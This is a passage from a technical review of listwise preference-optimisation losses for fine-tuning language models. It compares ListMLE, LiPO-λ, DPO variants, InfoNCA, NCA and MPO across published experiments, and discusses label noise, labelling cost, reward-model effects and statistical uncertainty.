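| All rounds | 56.02 | 72.50 |

The length-controlled gain of one point is small for a benchmark with 805 questions. The raw win rate rose by six points, which suggests that the model mainly learned from the larger pool to write longer answers. Reusing responses also makes the data partly off-policy. The worst response will often come from an early, weaker version of the model, so it may be an easier negative than a fresh one.

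### Wrong and nearly tied rankings

Longer lists are harder to rank because the responses' rewards are closer together. If rewards are normally distributed, the middle two in a list of four are on average 0.59 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.31 in a list of eight.

Some ranking mistakes do more damage than others. If a judge swaps A and B in the shared example, ListMLE's starting weights become +0.42 for A and +0.75 for B, so both still rise. If the judge puts D first and leaves the others in order, D gets +0.75, A +0.42, B −0.08 and C −1.08.

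Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, add protection against such errors to ListMLE. Their loss assumes that a fraction $\rho$ of the label's probability may belong to other rankings and prepares for the worst of them:

$$L_{\mathrm{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,L_{\mathrm{ListMLE}}(\text{labelled order})+\rho\,\max_{\text{order}}\,L_{\mathrm{ListMLE}}(\text{order}).$$

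Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, but sorting them from the model's lowest score to its highest gives the order with the highest ListMLE loss. ListMLE subtracts the sum of all scores, which is the same for every order, and adds the logarithm of the total $\exp(s)$ of the responses that remain at each choice. These totals stay largest when the low-scoring responses come first.

The extra term narrows the gaps between scores. If the scores in the shared example equal the rewards, setting $\rho$ to 0.1 reduces A's weight from +0.63 to +0.43 and D's from −0.78 to −0.62. For a single pair, the loss stops widening the gap once it reaches $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, which is 2.9 for $\rho=0.05$. When the model's order is the exact reverse of the label, the labelled order is already the worst one and the loss is plain ListMLE, so a wrong label that contradicts the model keeps its full weight.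 The method limits how far training can follow a label but, unlike the Mallows loss, does not reduce the weight of suspicious labels.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses by corrupting the training labels in two ways. *Near-tie* errors swap the two neighbouring responses with the closest ratings, and *top-rank* errors move a lower-ranked response to first place. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranked held-out responses whose labels were correct. The table shows its Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

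| Training labels | ListMLE | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% of lists | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie errors in all lists | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% of lists | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all lists | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Near-tie errors did little harm to ListMLE, even when every list contained one. With $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss was slightly less accurate than ListMLE on clean labels and more accurate by about the same amount in most of the noisy conditions. It clearly helped only when every list had the wrong response labeled as best, which is unrealistic. With $\rho=0.10$, it did worse than ListMLE in every row, so a developer who doesn't know how noisy the labels are could easily choose a harmful setting.

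Wu and colleagues also trained on fresh responses ranked by a reward model. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. Without the robust term, going from two responses to four lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 25.0 to 23.8 per cent and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's from 7.8 to 5.9. With the best $\rho$ for each model, the same change raised the rates from 27.7 to 28.9 and from 10.2 to 10.5. Wu and colleagues conclude that the robust term makes longer lists more reliable, but most of the improvement already appeared with two responses.

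### What a list of eight costs

A developer first generates the eight responses and labels them. A reward model that scores each response separately takes eight calls, whichever loss is used. With human judges, or a reward model that compares two responses at a time, the number of comparisons depends on the type of label. The table gives the number that is always enough if the judge is consistent and a program chooses each comparison based on the results of earlier ones.

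| Loss | Label needed | Comparisons for eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| One-against-rest | Best response | 7 |
| RCPO, top two | Best two, in order | 9 |
| DPO, one pair | Best and worst | 10 |
| ListMLE, all pairs | Full order | 16 |
| LiPO-λ, average winning probabilities | Result of every pair | 28 |

InfoNCA and NCA need rewards on a meaningful scale, which a ranking doesn't provide, but LiPO-λ can work without them. For a dataset with only human rankings, Liu, Qin and colleagues counted each win as 1 and each loss as 0 and averaged as usual. Three ranked responses then get the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so LiPO-λ treats every pair of neighbouring responses as equally far apart.

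Real judges are inconsistent, and one early mistake in a sorting procedure can affect the whole order. Comparing every pair averages out some of these mistakes, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. *TaP* (2025), a method for building preference datasets, collects one response per prompt from each of 65 models. Comparing every pair would take 2,080 comparisons per prompt, so *TaP* groups similar responses into five clusters and keeps one from each, which leaves ten pairs.

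Training on the full list takes eight forward and backward passes through the trained model and eight forward passes through the reference policy, compared with two of each for a DPO pair. With a fixed dataset, developers can compute the reference probabilities once and store them. The 28 pairs add little computation because they all reuse the same eight scores, and each needs only a subtraction and a logistic function.

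Zhao, Wang and Yin's timings confirm this. On 16 GPUs, training Mistral-7B took 3 hours 28 minutes with two responses per prompt. With eight, it took between 11 hours 39 minutes and 12 hours 56 minutes across seven losses. The all-pairs loss took 12 hours 38 minutes and ListMLE 12 hours 26 minutes, a difference they regard as random variation.

Memory can still be a problem, because a relative loss needs all eight scores to compute any update weight. One solution is to compute the scores first without storing the intermediate results, work out the weights, and then process the responses one at a time. This takes eight extra forward passes. NCA doesn't need the extra passes, because each weight depends only on the rewards and the response's own score.

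The other way to save compute is to sample many responses and train on only a few. LarPO's one-against-rest runs generated and scored ten responses but trained on four. *AMPO* (2025) selects a small subset from a larger pool based on extreme rewards or variety, and *HPS* can sample rejected responses at random, with hard ones more likely to be chosen.

A developer training on 512,000 responses could use eight for each of 64,000 prompts or two for each of 256,000. The list-size experiments don't show which is better, because they add responses while keeping the prompts the same, so training on longer lists also uses more computation.

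## Experiments that compare the losses directly

A fair comparison of losses would train every model on the same responses with the same labels and change just the loss. Only some published experiments do this, and the best loss differs among them.

### Seven losses on lists of eight

Liu, Qin and colleagues came close to this ideal in their LiPO experiments. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to give helpful answers in conversation, using part of Anthropic's HH dataset. Before training, they sampled eight responses per prompt and labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter reward model. They used lists made this way for all seven losses, with $\beta=0.05$.

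Each score is the percentage of comparisons in which a model's response beat the dataset's reference text. One judge was the reward model that had labelled the training data, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model from Google.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | HH, reward model | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, per response | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
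| Logistic, per response | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax, reward matching | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| All pairs, hinge loss | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| All pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| ListMLE | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals range from ±0.6 to ±1.3 points. LiPO-λ is clearly ahead on both tasks when scored by the reward model, but that model was also used to produce the labels and select the checkpoint. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ leads the all-pairs loss by 3.1 points on HH but by only 1.2 on TL;DR, where the intervals overlap. ListMLE and the all-pairs loss are hard to tell apart on either task.

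Liu, Qin and colleagues also tested whether LiPO-λ's lead came from its pair weights. They held the gain difference, the discount difference or both constant, and the full weights did best on both tasks. Holding both constant gives the ordinary all-pairs loss, so the result is good evidence that the weighting helps.

Their conclusion that per-response losses are not competitive is too broad, since they tested only two. The squared-error version is clearly flawed because it pulls every score towards a label between 0 and 1, so no response gets a negative weight at the start of training. In the shared example, the weights would be +2.0, +1.6, +0.6 and 0. The logistic version does push bad responses down, with weights of +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.5. But the experiment didn't include NCA or QRPO, which have different target scores.

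LiPO-λ's lead was less clear with a larger model, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. PaLM 2 scored LiPO-λ at 83.8 per cent on TL;DR and the all-pairs loss at 82.4 per cent. On HH, the figures were 69.8 and 68.8 per cent. The intervals overlap in both cases.

### What human raters preferred

Liu, Qin and colleagues also hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare responses from three of the trained models. For each set of responses, three people rated every response from 1 to 5 and picked the best or said they had no preference.

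| Task and model | All pairs: best, rating | ListMLE: best, rating | LiPO-λ: best, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 770M | 19%, 3.63 | 16%, 3.67 | 40%, 3.80 |
| HH, 770M | 20%, 3.66 | 20%, 3.66 | 27%, 3.72 |
| TL;DR, 11B | 25%, 3.86 | 19%, 3.81 | 27%, 3.90 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for LiPO-λ. Fifty raters did a median of 24.5 tasks each, so they probably judged about 400 posts. A lead of 40 to 19 per cent over that many posts would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Oddly, PaLM 2's ratings differed little between the losses on this task. With the larger model, the raters chose LiPO-λ only two points more often than the all-pairs loss, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

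A final test used lists of three human-ranked responses from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons with the reference text, the all-pairs loss 25.5 and ListMLE 23.5. The test had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over the all-pairs loss amounts to two or three prompts.

### Three rounds of fresh responses

Jin and colleagues compared four losses by running LarPO for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts with the small chat models Gemma2-2b-it and Mistral-7b-it. The reward model FsfairX labelled the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged separately by GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, and scores out of 100 on MixEval-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult questions.

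| Loss | Gemma, GPT-4 | Gemma, Llama 3 | Gemma, MixEval-Hard | Mistral, GPT-4 | Mistral, Llama 3 | Mistral, MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4 | 47.0 | 29.8 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 36.1 |
| DPO, one pair | 41.4 | 55.1 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| One against rest | 43.4 | 60.4 | 33.2 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |
| ListMLE | 49.8 | 63.1 | 35.6 | 38.0 | 48.8 | 42.0 |
| All pairs ("LambdaRank") | 43.8 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 40.3 | 52.0 | 44.0 |

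Jin and colleagues conclude that losses using the order of the list generally beat both DPO and the one-against-rest loss. The results support this for Gemma, where ListMLE leads by six points with GPT-4 as the judge. On Mistral, ListMLE falls slightly behind the one-against-rest loss, and with Llama 3 as the judge it falls below even DPO. Changing the judge also reverses the ranking of the one-against-rest and all-pairs losses on Gemma.

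The comparison with DPO is not quite fair because DPO had two responses per prompt and the other losses had four. DPO also used weaker preferred responses, since the best of two is usually weaker than the best of four. The other three losses also divided their four responses differently. The one-against-rest loss had one positive response, while ListMLE and the all-pairs loss had two positives and two negatives. It is unclear whether ListMLE still used the order within each half.

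### A different reward model, a different winner

In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and trained with labels from either of two reward models, the older LLM-Blender or the stronger FsfairX. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and from Mistral-Base, a version with supervised fine-tuning only. These are length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

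| Loss | Base, LLM-Blender | Base, FsfairX | Instruct, LLM-Blender | Instruct, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against rest | 31.6 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 43.0 |
| All pairs | 34.9 | 35.8 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| ListMLE | 31.1 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 39.6 |

On Mistral-Base, the one-against-rest loss trails the all-pairs loss by 3.3 points with LLM-Blender's labels but leads it by 5.7 with FsfairX's. A plausible reason is that the one-against-rest loss depends entirely on which response the reward model ranks first, so it should gain the most from a more accurate reward model. Using the top two responses as positives gives some protection against a wrong first choice.

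The results for the Instruct model don't fit this explanation well, because all three losses gained between 9 and 10.3 points from the better reward model. The reversal on Mistral-Base comes mostly from one run, the all-pairs loss with FsfairX, which gained only 0.9 points while its raw win rate fell from 37.2 to 34.1 per cent. On MixEval-Hard, the all-pairs loss stayed ahead on Mistral-Base with both reward models. A single unlucky training run could have produced much of the reversal.

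How the lists are built may also matter. With FsfairX and the Instruct model, the all-pairs loss led by 1.9 points when lists had four responses, but the one-against-rest loss led by 1.1 points in this second experiment. There, the one-against-rest loss compared the best of ten responses with the worst three, so it no longer pushed down the second-best response. Given how this loss weights its updates, that change should help it, but both gaps are small enough to be noise.

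### InfoNCA and NCA against DPO

Chen and colleagues used the fixed lists of four responses in UltraFeedback and took GPT-4's ratings as rewards. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with InfoNCA, NCA and three versions of DPO. Human raters compared each model's answers to the MT-Bench questions with those of the model trained with one-pair DPO.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to one-pair DPO |
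|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

They argue that InfoNCA and NCA do better because both are proven to converge to the ideal policy, while DPO with several pairs is not. The table supports this only weakly. The percentages in the last column are consistent with 160 judgements, two for each of the 80 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. NCA, InfoNCA and three-pair DPO are therefore indistinguishable. The AlpacaEval scores all lie between 90 and 93 because this older version of the benchmark uses a baseline model that almost any of these methods can beat.

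A large difference between InfoNCA and three-pair DPO is also unlikely because their update weights initially move the model in almost the same direction. Three-pair DPO starts with weights of +1.5 for the best response and −0.5 for each of the others, exactly twice those of the one-against-rest loss. At its default temperature of 0.01, InfoNCA is nearly a one-against-rest loss.

Removing the reference policy affected MT-Bench scores far more than changing the loss. When Chen and colleagues replaced the implicit score with $\beta$ times the response's log-probability, InfoNCA's score fell from 7.63 to 4.65 and NCA's from 7.52 to 5.82. Both models had moved much further from the starting model. Adding a fine-tuning term raised the scores only to 7.15 and 6.88.

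### Training on NDCG

In the 2024 version of *Permutative Preference Alignment*, Zhao, Wang and Yin compared eight losses on lists of eight responses. They drew each list from the four UltraFeedback responses and five from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, all labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. They trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B and measured win rates against the same models before preference training. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons. The average win rate also includes MT-Bench and two reward models, one of them the same ArmoRM that labelled the training lists.

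| Loss | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 58.0 | 74.8 | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 58.7 | 86.7 | 79.2 |
| All pairs | 57.2 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| All pairs, hinge loss | 61.0 | 83.3 | 79.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 58.7 | 86.1 | 80.7 |
| ListMLE | 57.1 | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| ApproxNDCG | 58.2 | 85.8 | 77.5 |
| NeuralNDCG | 61.6 | 87.5 | 80.8 |

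NeuralNDCG comes first in every column, but LiPO-λ is only 0.1 points behind on the Mistral average. On that average, one-pair DPO is more than 10 points behind the next loss, while the other losses are all within 3.3 points of each other. So for Mistral, using the whole list mattered much more than the choice of list loss. With Qwen on AlpacaEval, one-pair DPO beat both the all-pairs loss and ListMLE. Qwen is the smaller model and may be less able to use the extra responses, though these differences are also small enough to be noise.

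### MPO and its rivals

Gupta and colleagues tested MPO and W-MPO on the original four responses per prompt in UltraFeedback, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. LC is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral, LC | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, LC | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
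| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| DPO, all pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| One against rest | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

MPO beats the one-against-rest loss in all four columns, by between 1.1 and 3.2 points. This is the most direct test of whether moving good runners-up to the preferred side helps, and the result is consistent with the update weights. One-pair DPO also does surprisingly well. If it pairs the best response with the worst, which Gupta and colleagues describe as standard practice, it doesn't use the runner-up. But penalising runners-up can't fully explain the results, because the all-pairs loss pushes the runner-up upwards and still does poorly here.

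Gupta and colleagues' on-policy results look more impressive, but the reward model alone could account for MPO's 8.7-point lead over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.0 per cent on that model, compared with 40.3 for DPO, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct the figures were 28.2 and 26.8. Gupta and colleagues trained only MPO and copied the DPO figures from an earlier paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO. According to Jin and colleagues, that paper used LLM-Blender as its reward model. MPO's labels came from a newer one, Skywork-Reward. In LarPO, replacing LLM-Blender with a stronger reward model raised the Instruct model's win rate by 9 to 10 points with the loss unchanged.

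The comparison between MPO and W-MPO doesn't have this problem, because Gupta and colleagues trained both. W-MPO had a higher win rate than MPO on both Mistral (29.5 per cent against 28.2) and Llama (52.1 against 49.0).

In an experiment on Mistral, MPO with a quarter of the data had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with half. MPO trains on four responses per prompt and DPO on two, so both runs processed the same number of responses. The result favours longer lists over more prompts when the number of responses is fixed, although the two runs also used different losses. MPO also beat DPO when both had the same training time.

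### Why the results disagree

The clearest contradiction concerns the all-pairs loss. Here are its leads over one-pair DPO, in points:

| Study | Who wrote the responses | Model and measure | Lead of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The model in training | Gemma, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | +2.4 |
| Jin and colleagues | The model in training | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | +3.9 |
| Zhao, Wang and Yin | UltraFeedback models and a fine-tuned Llama | Mistral, AlpacaEval | +8.0 |
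| Zhao, Wang and Yin | UltraFeedback models and a fine-tuned Llama | Qwen, AlpacaEval | −0.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | UltraFeedback models | Mistral, human raters | −1.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | UltraFeedback models | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | −1.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | UltraFeedback models | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | −0.6 |

*Fixed or fresh responses.* The all-pairs loss can win without fresh responses. Zhao, Wang and Yin found its largest lead on a fixed dataset, and Liu, Qin and colleagues, who also used fixed lists, found that all the pairs worked better than one. On the measures in the table, however, the loss trailed one-pair DPO whenever the list contained only UltraFeedback's original four responses. On MT-Bench it scored slightly higher than one-pair DPO with Mistral in both studies, by 0.04 and 0.2 points out of 10. Zhao, Wang and Yin used these four responses too, but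 they added others, doubled the length of the list and replaced GPT-4's ratings with those of a reward model. Any of these changes could explain why their result differed. Relabelling the original four with ArmoRM and repeating the comparison would show whether the ratings are the problem.

Using new responses may matter more for some methods than for others. GRPO, which normally learns from new responses, reached length-controlled win rates of only 10.1 and 8.2 per cent when Gupta and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback's fixed responses.

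*Reward models.* Changing the reward model can move a win rate by 10 points, more than most changes of loss do. Differences in reward model account for much of the variation between papers, and possibly for the reversal on Mistral-Base. They can't explain the disagreements between Chen and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, who both started from UltraFeedback's ratings. Chen and colleagues found that InfoNCA beat one-pair DPO, while Gupta and colleagues found the opposite. These disagreements more likely come from tuning, different ways of choosing the DPO pair, and noise.

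*Tuning.* The best $\beta$ depends on the loss. For Mistral, Zhao, Wang and Yin chose 0.01 for one-pair DPO and 0.05 for the other losses. On Qwen, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 increased NeuralNDCG's lead over the all-pairs loss from 0.4 to 1.8 points, as measured by one of the reward models. Liu, Qin and colleagues used 0.05 for all seven losses, so part of LiPO-λ's advantage could come from that value suiting it better than the other losses. The much larger gaps at the bottom of their table are harder to explain this way.

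Only the LiPO study gives confidence intervals for its main results. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a raw win rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and one near 16 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3. Most gaps between list losses are no larger than two of these standard errors. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and none of the studies repeated its main runs to measure it.

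The evaluation can vary too. Jin and colleagues list Mistral-7B-Instruct before training at 17.1 per cent in one table and 21.1 in another. Its MixEval scores are identical in both tables, so it is probably the same model. The lower figure appears to come from the SimPO paper and the higher one from Jin and colleagues' own evaluation. The four-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst list losses on that model in their four-response experiment.

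It is also uncertain whether these rankings carry over to current models. T5, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and Qwen2 all date from 2024 or earlier, and LiPO-λ's lead on HH was smaller with the larger T5 model. Later comparisons are narrower. Tang and Feng compared full and partial rankings in 2025, but still on Llama 3, and found differences of one to three points. Qu and colleagues used newer Qwen models in 2026, but only to compare reward matching with GRPO and its variants on tasks with automatic checkers.

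### Was LiPO's softmax target too flat?

The softmax loss in LiPO is a reward-matching loss, like InfoNCA, but it performed far worse than the all-pairs loss. Liu, Qin and colleagues suggest that softmax losses work best when only a few items have positive labels, as with clicks on search results, whereas all eight responses in their lists were plausible.

The way they built the target may also have contributed. They divided each label by the sum of the labels, without the exponential that InfoNCA uses. A label is the response's average probability of winning against the list, counting the comparison with itself as one half. Eight labels therefore add up to 4. Even a response certain to beat the other seven has a label of 0.94 and a target share of 0.23. The second-best gets 0.20, and a flat target would give every response 0.125. Since a real reward model is less certain, the actual targets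 were probably even flatter.

This flatness doesn't change the initial direction of training. With a fully certain and consistent reward model, the starting weights of the softmax loss are exactly proportional to those of the all-pairs loss. The weights differ later because the softmax loss stops widening the gaps between scores once the best response's score is 0.14 above the second-best and 2.7 above the worst, while the all-pairs loss keeps widening them.

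The claim that the flat target held the softmax loss back is therefore only an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. With $\beta=0.05$, even a gap of 0.14 means the best response's probability has grown about 17 times as much as the second-best's, so the ideal policy is far from flat. Chen and colleagues also tried InfoNCA at a temperature of 3.33, where a response rated two points higher gets a target share only 1.8 times as large, and found that temperature mattered less than $\beta$.

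To settle whether the flat target caused the low win rate, an experiment could repeat the LiPO softmax run with the same lists, labels and T5-large model, but compute the target as a softmax of the labels at several temperatures. With a fully certain reward model, the best response's target share would rise from 0.23 to about 0.71 at a temperature of 0.1 and to 0.92 at 0.05. Each temperature would need its own search over $\beta$, because the ideal policy depends on the product of the two. If the win rate on TL;DR rose from 75 per cent to near the all-pairs loss's 88.5, the flat target was the cause. If it stayed near 75, the result would be evidence against reward matching more generally, at least for lists like these.
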